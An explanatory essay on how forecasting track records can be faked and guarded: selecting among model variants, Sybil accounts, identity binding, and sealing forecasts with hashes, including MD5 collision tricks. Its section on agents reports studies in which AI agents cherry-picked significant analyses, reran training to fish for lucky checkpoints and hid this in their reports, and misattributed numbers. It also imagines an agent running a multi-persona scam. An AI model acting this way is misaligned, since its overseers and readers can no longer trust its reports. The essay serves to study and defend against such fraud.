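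Finally, this kind of selection can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists each let one AI bot trade for them, and each bot has an even chance of beating the market in any month. After ten months, about ten of the bots will have beaten it every time. Their owners post these true results, while most of the other 9,990 owners post nothing. The ten owners may have hidden nothing, but readers see ten perfect records and very few ordinary ones.

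Intent matters for deciding whom to blame or ban, but not for how far a reader should discount the record.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-documented case of a developer choosing among versions involves general chatbots, not forecasters. Chatbot Arena let companies test models privately before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million of the site's head-to-head comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private models, the researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous entries to their makers.

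Meta's 27 private variants were the most from any company, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks brought its total to 43. Google was next with 10 and Amazon had 7, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

The main dispute is over how much this inflated the scores. The paper simulated a company that tests up to 50 variants with an average true score of 1,200 and publishes the best. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. The researchers also entered two versions of a Cohere model in the real Arena, where they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models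 between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this determined the result. By its own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks toward zero as new users vote. It said its policy, public since March 2024, let any provider test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also pointed out that the scores of Cohere's two identical copies differed by no more than the expected noise.

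That last point is true, but a company that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from the noise. The copies' margins of about 20 points also allow a rough check on the size of the effect. If they are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would narrow the margins and reduce this error. So luck alone probably adds 10 or 20 points, much closer to LMArena's estimate than to 100. But the identical copies showed that even a gain that small can move a model up several places.

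A larger gain requires variants that really differ, and part of that gain is then deserved. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is one of the purposes of a benchmark. It also keeps collecting votes after release, which reduces the effect of a lucky start. Once there are as many new votes as old ones, about half of the luck is gone. For companies that test more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the winner's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes from after the release. These votes are a kind of fresh test because they are cast after the winner has been selected.

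New votes can't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one the public gets. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a special version tuned to please voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks*. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did much worse when it entered the ranking.

Smaller experiments show that a winner's advantage can shrink or disappear on new material. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested variants of small coding agents, and three came out ahead in their first trials. On new tasks, two did slightly worse than the original agent. The third did 4.1 percentage points better, but failed a statistical test of whether the gain held across different software projects. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using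 one year's data, and about two-thirds of the gain disappeared on a later year's data. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each, so a developer who compares them on two or three runs is mostly choosing by luck.

### Agents that report their best results

AI agents already select their own results in some experiments. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated data on 2,000 participants in an invented employment program that had no effect on anything. They gave the data to AI agents and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would wrongly find a significant effect about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88%, and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna in 97 out of 99.

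The agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured at two dates. If these 18 measures were independent, at least one would look significant by chance in 60% of datasets. The agents could also pick subgroups and change the statistical model. Choosing among results this way is the hidden-forecasts version of the trick, applied to data analysis.

The researchers then checked whether the agents were choosing analyses by their results. They reset Luna, gave it random portions of the same data and recorded whether it picked its original analysis again. It did so on 10.1% of the portions where that analysis looked as good as before or better, but on 0.3% of the others. In a separate test on real data about immigration and support for welfare, Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was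 significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, chose the same analysis consistently when given data from a well-known study of the minimum wage.

The request for a compelling finding pushed the agents toward selection, although they were also told to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Asking an agent for "an impressive forecasting record" would push it in much the same way.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe something closer to the scam. They gave two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better method for training AI models. When the agents failed to make much progress, both started repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). It mentioned them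 only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own in its report.

Both agents recognized in their working notes that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Without the lucky reruns, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, adjusted for its slower training, achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had published.

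Agents can also mislead themselves by selecting results that look like improvements and then believing them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used the logs of earlier agent runs to check results that agents had taken for improvements. In a contest to train a small language model faster, only 16% of these results truly beat the agent's previous best, but the agents built on 91% of the supposed improvements. In a chip-design task, 29% beat the previous best.

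Many of the misleading numbers in AI agents' reports are real. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 research papers by AI agents, of which only 21 had passed an AI judge's integrity check. The researchers traced a sample of the numbers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed. Some of this may be carelessness, so it is weaker evidence of selection than the reruns. Still, confirming that a number exists is a poor check on a paper's claim, much as confirming a forecast's timestamp is a poor check on a forecasting record.

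Strict rules seem to help. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a contest in which agents try to train a model faster, and some agents in earlier rounds manipulated the number of samples to pass its statistical test. The company now requires exactly eight training runs from fixed random starting points, and counts a record only if the average clears a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand attempts. An automated monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports.

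In all these experiments, the agents selected among attempts at a single task and reported under one name. No experiment gave an agent a forecasting site, a supply of accounts and a reason to want a reputation. It is therefore an inference that an agent would, without being told to, open accounts under different names, give them contradictory forecasts and promote the winner. But agents have coordinated unprompted in other settings. Understanding AI describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents organized themselves into teams and divided up the work.

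An agent might also run the scam without planning to. Suppose a company tells an agent to sell a market newsletter, and the agent tries 200 personas with different opinions and closes those that attract few subscribers. Readers subscribe to whoever has been right lately, so the personas with wrong forecasts close first. After five forecasts that each have an even chance of being right, about six of the 200 personas will have perfect records. The agent's log would contain only routine marketing tests, and subscribers to those six would see an unbroken run of correct forecasts, as Paulos's 500 customers did.

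## Tying forecasts to one responsible party

Readers can't judge whether luck explains a winning record unless they know how many other identities the same controller ran. A register (a site or database that records forecasts publicly) can supply that number only if it links each identity to its controller, which is called identity binding. It must first decide what counts as one forecaster.

### Five ways to count forecasters

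A human forecaster is one person however many names they use, but a register of AI forecasters could count accounts, instances, model versions, configurations (a model together with its prompt and tools) or controllers. The choice matters in three common situations. A firm might run 50 bots on one model, each with a different prompt. Two rival firms might build forecasters on the same model. Or a firm's bot might make 100 forecasts, switch to a newer model and make 100 more.

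| What the register counts | One firm with 50 bots | Two rivals using one model | Model replaced halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 forecasters | 2 forecasters | 1 record of 200 forecasts |
| Instances | Thousands | Thousands | At least 200 records of one forecast |
| Model versions | 1 forecaster | 1 forecaster | 2 records of 100 |
| Configurations | 50 forecasters | 2 forecasters | 2 records of 100 |
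| Controllers | 1 forecaster | 2 forecasters | 1 record of 200 |

Instances are the easiest to rule out, because a bot usually starts a new one for each question, so none would build up a track record. Keeping records by model version fails for the rivals, because one firm's bad forecasts would count against the other, which may have better prompts and news sources. Keeping records by account separates the rivals correctly, but it also makes one firm's 50 bots look like 50 unrelated forecasters, which is how the many-names version of the scam works.

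That leaves configurations and controllers, and a register needs both.

### Why skill and responsibility come apart

A bot's forecasting skill seems to depend mostly on its configuration. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs its own bots on many models with one shared prompt, and ranked 65 of them in spring 2026. The best scored 11.3 and the twelfth 5.9, on a scale where zero is about average for the group. The margins of error were roughly four points either way, so some of that gap may be luck. When these bots competed against outside developers' bots, none reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, searched several news and research services and combined multiple runs.

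Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) found that the choice of model made the largest difference to how well a bot forecasts, and that good scaffolding (the prompts, tools and code around a model) was worth about nine months of progress in the models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* adds that scaffolding matters much more when every competitor already uses a leading model. A firm's bots can differ in both, so a good record from one is weak evidence about the others.

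The controller has to be responsible for disclosure, because only the controller knows how many configurations it tried and which ones it shut down. A firm could also escape a configuration's bad record by changing one word of the prompt, which creates a new configuration.

A register can handle this by recording the controller and the configuration in separate fields, so that a visitor who opens the page of one of the firm's 50 bots can see the other 49. Shared databases of disease forecasts already label the team and the model separately, according to their documentation, *Model metadata*, and some let each team mark only one model as "primary". ECMWF, the European weather centre, lets a team enter up to three AI models in its forecasting contest, according to its *Submitting Forecasts*.

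Some contests instead split one group's entries across several identities. In a competition to label cell types, HIPC's *Submission Rules & Eligibility* allows one entry per team but directs a group with several methods to register each as a separate team. This makes one laboratory with five methods look like five laboratories.

When a firm replaces its model, the register should start a new record for the new configuration and keep the old one under the same controller. A customer deciding whether to trust the next forecast will care most about the new record. Someone checking for fraud needs both, because the firm may have switched models to hide a poor record.

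Current contests are looser about this. Metaculus (2026) invited developers to enter an early version of a bot in its summer tournament and improve it during the contest, so a final score can combine results from several configurations. This is reasonable for a contest meant to encourage better bots, but it makes the score harder to use as a track record. Metaculus's 2024 rules partly addressed this problem by requiring prize winners to describe any significant updates.

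An AI agent that opens accounts and chooses their forecasts without instructions may itself be the controller. A register can't fine an agent, and banning it does little if someone can start another copy. The register should therefore list the person or firm that operates the agent as the responsible party.

### The Sybil attack

In computer science, a Sybil attack is one party posing as many to gain an advantage. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) describes networks where computers store copies of files on several other machines for safety. If one attacker secretly runs all those machines, the extra copies provide no protection.

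Douceur asked whether such a network could tell its members apart without a trusted authority to identify them. One way is to set each member a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a puzzle that the weakest honest member's computer can solve in an hour. But an attacker with 1,000 times that computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in the hour and pass as 1,000 members. The network also has to test everybody at once, because otherwise even a single slow computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect a new identity each time.

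Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. And if members test newcomers at different times, a weak attacker can pass one group's tests under one name, then another group's under a different name. Douceur concluded that a large network without a central authority can't realistically prevent Sybil attacks.

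A forecasting register has a central operator, so this result doesn't rule out a secure register. But the operator still has to find out which accounts belong to the same person, and in practice it relies on phone companies, banks or governments for that. Douceur warned that systems often depend on an outside authority without their designers noticing, and that an unrelated change can then break them.

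A register that counts distinct e-mail addresses can count one person as two. For example, Metaculus explained in its 2024 bot rules that people with a Google address could open a bot account alongside their personal one by adding a plus sign and some text to the address.

Forecasting is also more exposed than many of the systems considered in research on Sybil attacks. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, discuss recommendation sites, where an attacker needs enough fake accounts to outvote the real users who rate an item, typically no more than 1% of all users. The more users a site has, the more fake accounts this takes. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, proves a similar result for one type of market. As the market grows, lying through many identities becomes unprofitable unless one party keeps a fixed share of all the identities.

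A forecasting site does not gain this protection as it grows. A scammer needs 1,024 accounts to guarantee that one of them answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the site has two thousand users or two million, and the accounts are harder to notice among two million.

### What a fake record costs

To guarantee one perfect record on *n* yes-or-no events, a scammer needs 2ⁿ identities, one for each possible set of outcomes. At $5 per identity, that costs $5,120 for ten events and $5,242,880 for twenty. The operator of a forecast register might conclude that a small fee makes any record of twenty forecasts safe.

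A swindler doesn't need a perfect record, because 16 correct forecasts out of 20 would also impress customers. A guesser does at least that well about 0.6% of the time on even-odds events, so 506 guessing accounts, which cost $2,530 in total, have a 95% chance of producing at least one such record.

| Record the swindler wants | Chance of success | Accounts | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Certain | 1,024 | $5,120 |
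| 20 of 20 | Certain | 1,048,576 | $5,242,880 |
| At least 18 of 20 | 95% | 14,886 | $74,430 |
| At least 16 of 20 | 95% | 506 | $2,530 |
| At least 15 of 20 | 95% | 144 | $720 |
| At least 20 of 23 | Certain | 4,096 | $20,480 |

The last row relies on coordinating the accounts' forecasts. With three events and two accounts, one always answering yes and the other always answering no, one account is certain to get at least two right. Mathematicians have found similar arrangements for longer lists, originally to correct errors in transmitted data. For 23 events, there are 8,388,608 possible sequences of outcomes, and any one account's forecasts have at most three mistakes for 2,048 of them. An arrangement called the Golay code sets the forecasts of 4,096 accounts so that exactly one account makes at most three mistakes, whatever the outcomes. Guaranteeing a perfect record on the same events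 would cost about $42 million, because it would take one account for every possible sequence.

Suppose a convincing record is worth $100,000 in subscriptions. An account that guesses at random has a 0.59% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 forecasts right, so it is worth about $590 to the swindler. Any account fee below that leaves an expected profit on at least the first account. If customers instead required ten correct forecasts out of ten, the fee would have to be about $98.

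Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example of how little a small fee can do to deter extra identities. Participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities they hold, and each identity costs 0.1. If three other identities are taking part, someone expects to gain 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending the calculation shows that the gain peaks at 14 identities, and that the fee would have to rise to 1.5, or 15% of the reward, before a second identity stopped being profitable. A register can also change how it scores and pays forecasters so that extra identities earn less.

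A refundable deposit is a weaker deterrent than a fee of the same size because the swindler loses only the use of the money. At 5% annual interest, tying up $100 for each of 1,024 accounts for ten weeks costs less than $1,000. A deposit deters fraud mainly if the register can detect linked accounts and keep their deposits. It therefore adds a penalty to another method of identity binding, but doesn't show who controls each account.

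### Account rules and identity checks

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a rule limiting each person to one entry. Metaculus' general competition rules, last changed in June 2025, include the line "You may enter a Competition only once." Metaculus forbids using several e-mail addresses, identities or devices to get around this, and can disqualify anyone who does. In its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the rule for bots is "One prize-eligible bot per user", and developers must let Metaculus inspect their code on request.

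The bot rule limits how many bots can win money, but not how many can build a record. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in that tournament, which did no harm because their names begin with "metac" and list the model and news service each one uses. Two outside bots in the top five, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, also share a name, which suggests a common maker, but a swindler would choose unrelated names to hide the connection.

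A rule like this binds only people who obey it or get caught. Metaculus may ask winners for proof of identity before it pays them, which can catch someone who tries to collect two prizes. But someone who controls 1,024 accounts has to show a document only for the one that wins, and nobody checks who owned the 1,023 that lost. For identity checks to cover the losing accounts too, a register has to carry them out when each account opens, before anyone knows which forecasts will be right.

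Some contests check entrants at the start. For a student tournament run with the research organisation RAND, Metaculus (2025) allowed one account per person, asked for a school e-mail address and verified eligibility by hand. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, has each team e-mail the organisers for a private upload folder (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). An e-mail proves little about who sent it, but a person setting up folders one at a time would presumably notice a thousand new teams.

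The COVID-19 Forecast Hub automatically accepts a model's forecasts only from people its team has already authorized to submit them. This protects a team against impostors but does not stop one person from registering as two teams.

Automatic tests for fake accounts have become weak. Mohaisen and Kim pointed out in 2013 that attackers who control thousands of hijacked computers can pass checks on internet addresses. Attackers can also get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, by having visitors to their own websites solve them.

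Metaculus covers the cost of running AI models for bots in its seasonal tournament. This subsidy helps students and hobbyists take part, but it would also cover most of a swindler's running costs unless someone checks who is requesting it. One of Metaculus's partners, the news service AskNews, asks developers for their name, a social media profile and their affiliation before it renews free access.

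### Personhood credentials and identifiers for AI systems

A register that checks passports collects far more information than it needs to enforce one account per person. It only has to confirm that each applicant hasn't opened an account before.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a way for a trusted intermediary to give each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community without learning which identifier it is. In the paper's illustration, the applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with his or her real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant then takes out the sheet, which now carries a pseudonym and a valid signature. A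 cryptographic technique called blind signatures can do the same electronically.

The intermediary could still guess which pseudonym belongs to an applicant by watching which one appears right after it signs that applicant's envelope. Applicants can prevent this by waiting a random length of time before using their pseudonyms.

In the 2024 paper *Personhood credentials*, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a similar system in response to AI. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential, perhaps after meeting them in person. Holders can then prove to a website that they are real people without revealing their names, and they appear under a different pseudonym on each site. Neither the issuer nor the websites can connect the pseudonyms. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or forge the cryptography.

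An older proposal would not require official documents. Once a year, organisers in many towns would hold an event and give a random token to everyone who attends. Holding the events at the same time would satisfy Douceur's condition that the tests be simultaneous, because nobody can attend two events at once.

Personhood credentials would make it much harder to run 1,024 accounts, since the swindler would need 1,024 people. But someone with one legitimate account on each of 20 forecasting sites could still make different forecasts on each and advertise the best, and the credentials' privacy protections would keep anyone from linking the accounts. Friedman and Resnick's system offers a partial remedy, since it lets several communities agree to count as one and accept a single identifier per person. A person might also obtain credentials from several issuers, so a register that accepts more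 than one issuer has to allow for duplicates.

An AI forecaster can't get its own credential because it isn't a person. A register could require a human or a company to sponsor each bot, and could list each sponsor's bots together. The sponsor could remain pseudonymous.

*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about the system, much as a tail number identifies a particular aircraft. A forecasting register could use these identifiers to confirm which model and tools produced a forecast. In the case of the model replaced halfway, this would help to date the switch.

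An identifier for each AI instance wouldn't reveal how many bots a controller runs unless it also names the party that started the instance. Work on standards has moved in that direction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, extends the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons so that an agent can carry proof of which user authorized it and for what. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how existing identity standards should apply to AI agents.

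Other standards do little against fake records. ERC-8004, which developers proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives an agent a lasting public identity to which others can attach feedback. This prevents a swindler from rewriting an agent's history. But anyone can register as many agents as they like, so a swindler can still create a thousand and publicize only the one with the best record. The proposal lists Sybil attacks as a risk.

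Even a strict standard covers only the agents that use it. A scammer can run a freely downloadable model without any identifier, then paste its forecasts into accounts that supposedly belong to humans.

### Rented names, affiliates and collusion

Identity checks establish whose name is on an account, but someone else may decide its forecasts. A swindler can pay people to open accounts in their own names and hand over the passwords. Every document would be genuine, and every personhood credential would belong to a different living person.

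The cost of an identity is then whatever people charge for the use of their name. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that if people buy identities from a third party, the price will follow supply and demand. Someone who rents out their name for a forecasting site takes little risk and may not know what it is for, so the price could be low. A credential that also opens the owner's bank account or tax records would presumably cost far more to rent, because the owner has more to lose. This is a reason for registers to accept a credential people already use elsewhere instead of creating their own.

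A company owner can do this without recruiting strangers by setting up ten subsidiaries, each with its own forecasting service. Each subsidiary will pass a check of company documents, so the register also has to record who owns it and who shares in its profits. Firms under common ownership need to be treated as one controller, as the 50 bots would be.

Collusion is even harder to detect because it needs no false names. Sixteen friends, each with one account under a real name, could agree to each submit a different set of answers to seven yes-or-no questions and split whatever the winner earns. If they choose the right sets, one of them is certain to get at least six answers right. The group counts as a single controller under the definition used here, because it decides the forecasts together and shares the gain, but identity documents would not reveal that.

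Metaculus's 2024 rules allowed only one bot per person or team. Other registers could have forecasters sign a statement that nobody else directs their forecasts or shares in the rewards. If a member talks or a statistical check finds signs of coordination, a false statement would give the register grounds to ban the whole group or sue. Larger groups are more likely to have someone who talks. A ring of 16 may well stay secret, but it is unlikely to fake a long record. Even if all 16 accounts give different answers, the chance that one of them gets ten out of ten is only 1.6%.

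### Distrust of newcomers and the case for pseudonyms

Weak identity binding also hurts honest forecasters. Friedman and Resnick modeled this harm with strangers who meet in pairs and can each either cooperate or take advantage of the other. Everyone can look up an identifier's past behavior, but anyone can drop an identifier and return as a newcomer. If players trust newcomers, a player can gain by cheating, changing names and cheating again. To prevent this, established players have to treat newcomers, including honest ones, badly some of the time, so that changing names puts a player at a disadvantage.

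Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better than this one in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Under this arrangement, each player loses on average about half the value of one cooperative meeting over a lifetime. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average payoff falls by about 5%, and it falls further when turnover is higher.

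Their model is about people who behave badly and escape the consequences, whereas a forecasting record is supposed to show skill. Readers of forecasts are also correct to distrust newcomers, because a new account with ten correct calls may be the only one its owner kept out of a thousand. But honest newcomers bear the burden in both cases. Suppose a forecaster calls even-odds events correctly 60% of the time, and a reader accepts a 1% chance of mistaking luck for skill. If the reader knows that the forecaster has only one account, the forecaster has an even chance of passing the reader's test after about 135 forecasts. That rises to about 455 forecasts if there could be 1,000 accounts, and about 790 if there could be a million.

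Honest forecasters therefore have a reason to want identity binding, but many also have good reasons not to give their names. A civil servant may not be free to predict a minister's resignation in public, and an engineer who knows that an employer's product will be late may not be free to say so. Someone living under a dictatorship could go to prison for an accurate forecast about the regime. Requiring real names keeps out some of the people with the most to contribute, and it creates a list of those who do register that a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

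Real names don't guarantee honesty either. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that in a polarized setting, identifying speakers can make misinformation worse, and that anonymity can help public debate.

To calculate how much a forecasting record proves, a reader needs to know how many accounts are behind it, but not their owner's name. Moore (2018) distinguishes names that are easy to replace from names that last. A durable identity doesn't have to be a real name, as long as it stays the same within its setting. A pseudonym that the forecaster can't abandon or duplicate is nearly as useful to a reader of forecasts as proof of legal identity, though it is less useful to a cheated customer who wants to sue.

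One compromise is to require more identification from forecasters who have more influence. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) proposes that small accounts stay fully pseudonymous, while more influential ones privately link to a legal identity. If a forecasting register adopted this rule unchanged, losing accounts would never reach the threshold and would escape the check, just as they do when only prize winners are checked. A register could instead require an anonymous one-per-person credential from everyone at the start, and ask for a legal name only from those who sell their forecasts or win large prizes.

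Fees are a poor substitute because they exclude people who can't afford them. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee high enough to stop wealthy players from cheating keeps poor players out. A $590 fee would deter a guesser who hopes to earn $100,000 from 16 correct calls out of 20, but it would also turn away a student who only wants to find out whether they forecast well. Credentials also exclude people if the issuer requires documents they don't have or an office visit they can't make. A register could let these people forecast without a credential and mark their records as unbound, so readers know to demand a longer run of forecasts.

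## Registering forecasts before the outcome is known

Linking accounts to whoever controls them shows how many names that controller used to produce a winning record. But the controller could still rewrite or backdate a forecast made under one of those names. A register can prevent this by having forecasters enter each forecast, with its date and author, before the outcome is known, in a record that nobody can alter.

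The simplest way to register a forecast is to post it in public. But some forecasters have good reasons to wait before revealing theirs. A newsletter sells its forecasts, and a public prediction that a bank will fail might help to bring it down. These forecasters can publish a commitment, a code that fixes the forecast without revealing it. George's *Sealed Predictions* quotes a user of the LessWrong forum who in January 2011 posted the code for a prediction on a subject the user wasn't yet ready to raise.

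### How to seal a forecast

The code usually comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Sealing a forecast takes four steps:

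1. Write a file with the exact question, the probability, the author's name, the closing date (the last moment at which a forecast on that question counts) and a serial number.
2. Add a long random string generated by a computer.
3. Publish the file's SHA-256 hash with a trusted timestamp.
4. After the outcome is known, publish the file, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result.

| Part | What could happen without it |
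|---|---|
| Exact question | The forecaster decides afterward what "trouble in the markets" meant |
| Probability | A 55% hunch becomes a confident prediction |
| Author's name | Someone else copies the hash and claims the forecast once it is open |
| Closing date | The forecaster enters a forecast when the result is already clear |
| Serial number | Nobody notices that other sealed forecasts exist |
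| Random string | Readers work out the forecast by guessing |
| Hash | The forecaster changes the text |
| Timestamp | The forecaster backdates the text |

A timestamping service adds the current time to the hash and digitally signs both, without seeing the forecast. A notice in a printed newspaper can also establish the date. The old method of mailing oneself a sealed letter is much weaker, because a forecaster can mail an empty, unsealed envelope, then fill and seal it after the event.

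The serial number helps only if the register assigns it, since a forecaster could otherwise write "no. 7" on every file. The register should publish the number next to the hash. It should also publish the question and the closing date, unless the topic has to stay secret.

### Guessing a sealed text

A hash hides a forecast only if the file's contents are hard to guess. If the file contains only a known question and a whole-number percentage, there are 101 possible files, and anyone can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match.

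In November 2026 a cryptographer made this mistake with a much longer text. He had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) names him as Charles Hoskinson, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) attributes the hash to Nadim Kobeissi. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the hash was posted on a Sunday and had been reversed by 7:10 on Monday morning. The security researcher Michael DeBono had used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched.

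The title was 16 words long and full of technical terms. The Block repeated the calculation and got the same match. The hash function, SHA3-256, worked as it should. The mistake was leaving out the random string. Adding 128 random bits (32 characters) would have forced DeBono to try about 3 × 10³⁸ files for each candidate title.

### Twelve winners with one hash

The random string stops readers from learning the forecast early. To stop the forecaster from later substituting a different forecast, the hash function must be collision resistant, which means that nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one by trial and error takes about 2^(*b*/2) attempts for a hash of *b* bits. For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years on a machine that tries a billion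 billion files a second.

MD5, an older function with 128-bit hashes, lost this property in 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and co-authors found a shortcut for finding collisions. Many practitioners expected little harm because the colliding files were mostly gibberish.

On November 30, 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had correctly predicted the result with a Sony PlayStation 3. They said they would publish only the MD5 hash of their prediction, to avoid influencing voters, and release the document after the election.

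Further down the same page, they explained how they were cheating. They had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, and all twelve had the published hash. They showed ten of the files, which named Barack Obama, John McCain, Mitt Romney, John Edwards, Fred Thompson, Ralph Nader, Al Gore, Jeb Bush, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They held back the other two as a challenge to readers, saying only that the missing names should be obvious. These were presumably Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani, who led their parties' national polls at the time. A real swindler would have kept all twelve files secret until Obama won, then published the one naming him and deleted the rest.

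The trick works because MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates a 128-bit internal state after each one. If two files reach the same state and are identical from there on, they end with the same hash. Stevens and colleagues could take two files with any contents and calculate extra data for each that brought them to the same state. They put this data in a hidden image inside each PDF.

They then merged the files in stages, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until all twelve shared one state. Each collision merged two groups into one, so this took eleven collisions. With a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC, each collision took less than two days, so the whole set needed about three weeks of computing at most. They had originally planned for eight candidates. After the announcement of that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which Gore shared, they added four more files, which required four more collisions.

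Nobody could have exposed the trick by examining the winning file, because each of the twelve PDFs contained only one candidate's name. In a 2005 demonstration by Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks, by contrast, each of two colliding documents contained both texts and displayed one, so an expert could find the other. Because the twelve PDFs shared a hash, a digital signature on one was valid for all of them, and a trusted timestamp would have been too. Even a register that numbered every entry and forbade deletion would have counted the twelve predictions as one.

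John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno had already described a more flexible version, which they called the Nostradamus attack. The forecaster publishes the hash first and writes the prediction after the event. The Cryptopals programming exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* applies it to the scores of all 2,430 games in a baseball season, which have far too many possible combinations to prepare a prediction for each in advance.

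The forecaster runs the same kind of tournament on 2ᵏ arbitrary starting states and publishes the final hash. After the season, they write down the real scores and try different filler text until the file reaches one of those 2ᵏ states, which takes about 2^(*b*−*k*) attempts. The attack is infeasible against SHA-256, because even with 2⁸⁰ starting states, more than all the world's computers could store, the last step would take 2¹⁷⁶ attempts.

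Stevens and colleagues concluded that nobody should use MD5 for this purpose anymore, and they expected its successor, SHA-1, to fail eventually too. In 2017, a team that included Stevens produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The LessWrong user's 2011 commitment used a SHA-1 hash, so someone making a similar commitment today could prepare two predictions that match the same hash.

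### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms or mention hash functions in their statement. The actions that the US National Security Agency recommended that week, as listed in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, concern public-key algorithms, digital signatures and the checks that devices run on their built-in software. They don't mention hash functions either.

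Outsiders mostly suspect that the warning is about elliptic curves, the mathematics behind many digital signatures. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) infers that one common curve is much weaker than people had assumed, but notes that no public paper reports this. Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) also takes the warning to be about elliptic curves.

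Some indirect evidence suggests that hash functions are safe. The companies say their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions such as SHA-256. This isn't conclusive for sealed forecasts, because SLH-DSA was designed to stay secure even if someone learned to find collisions.

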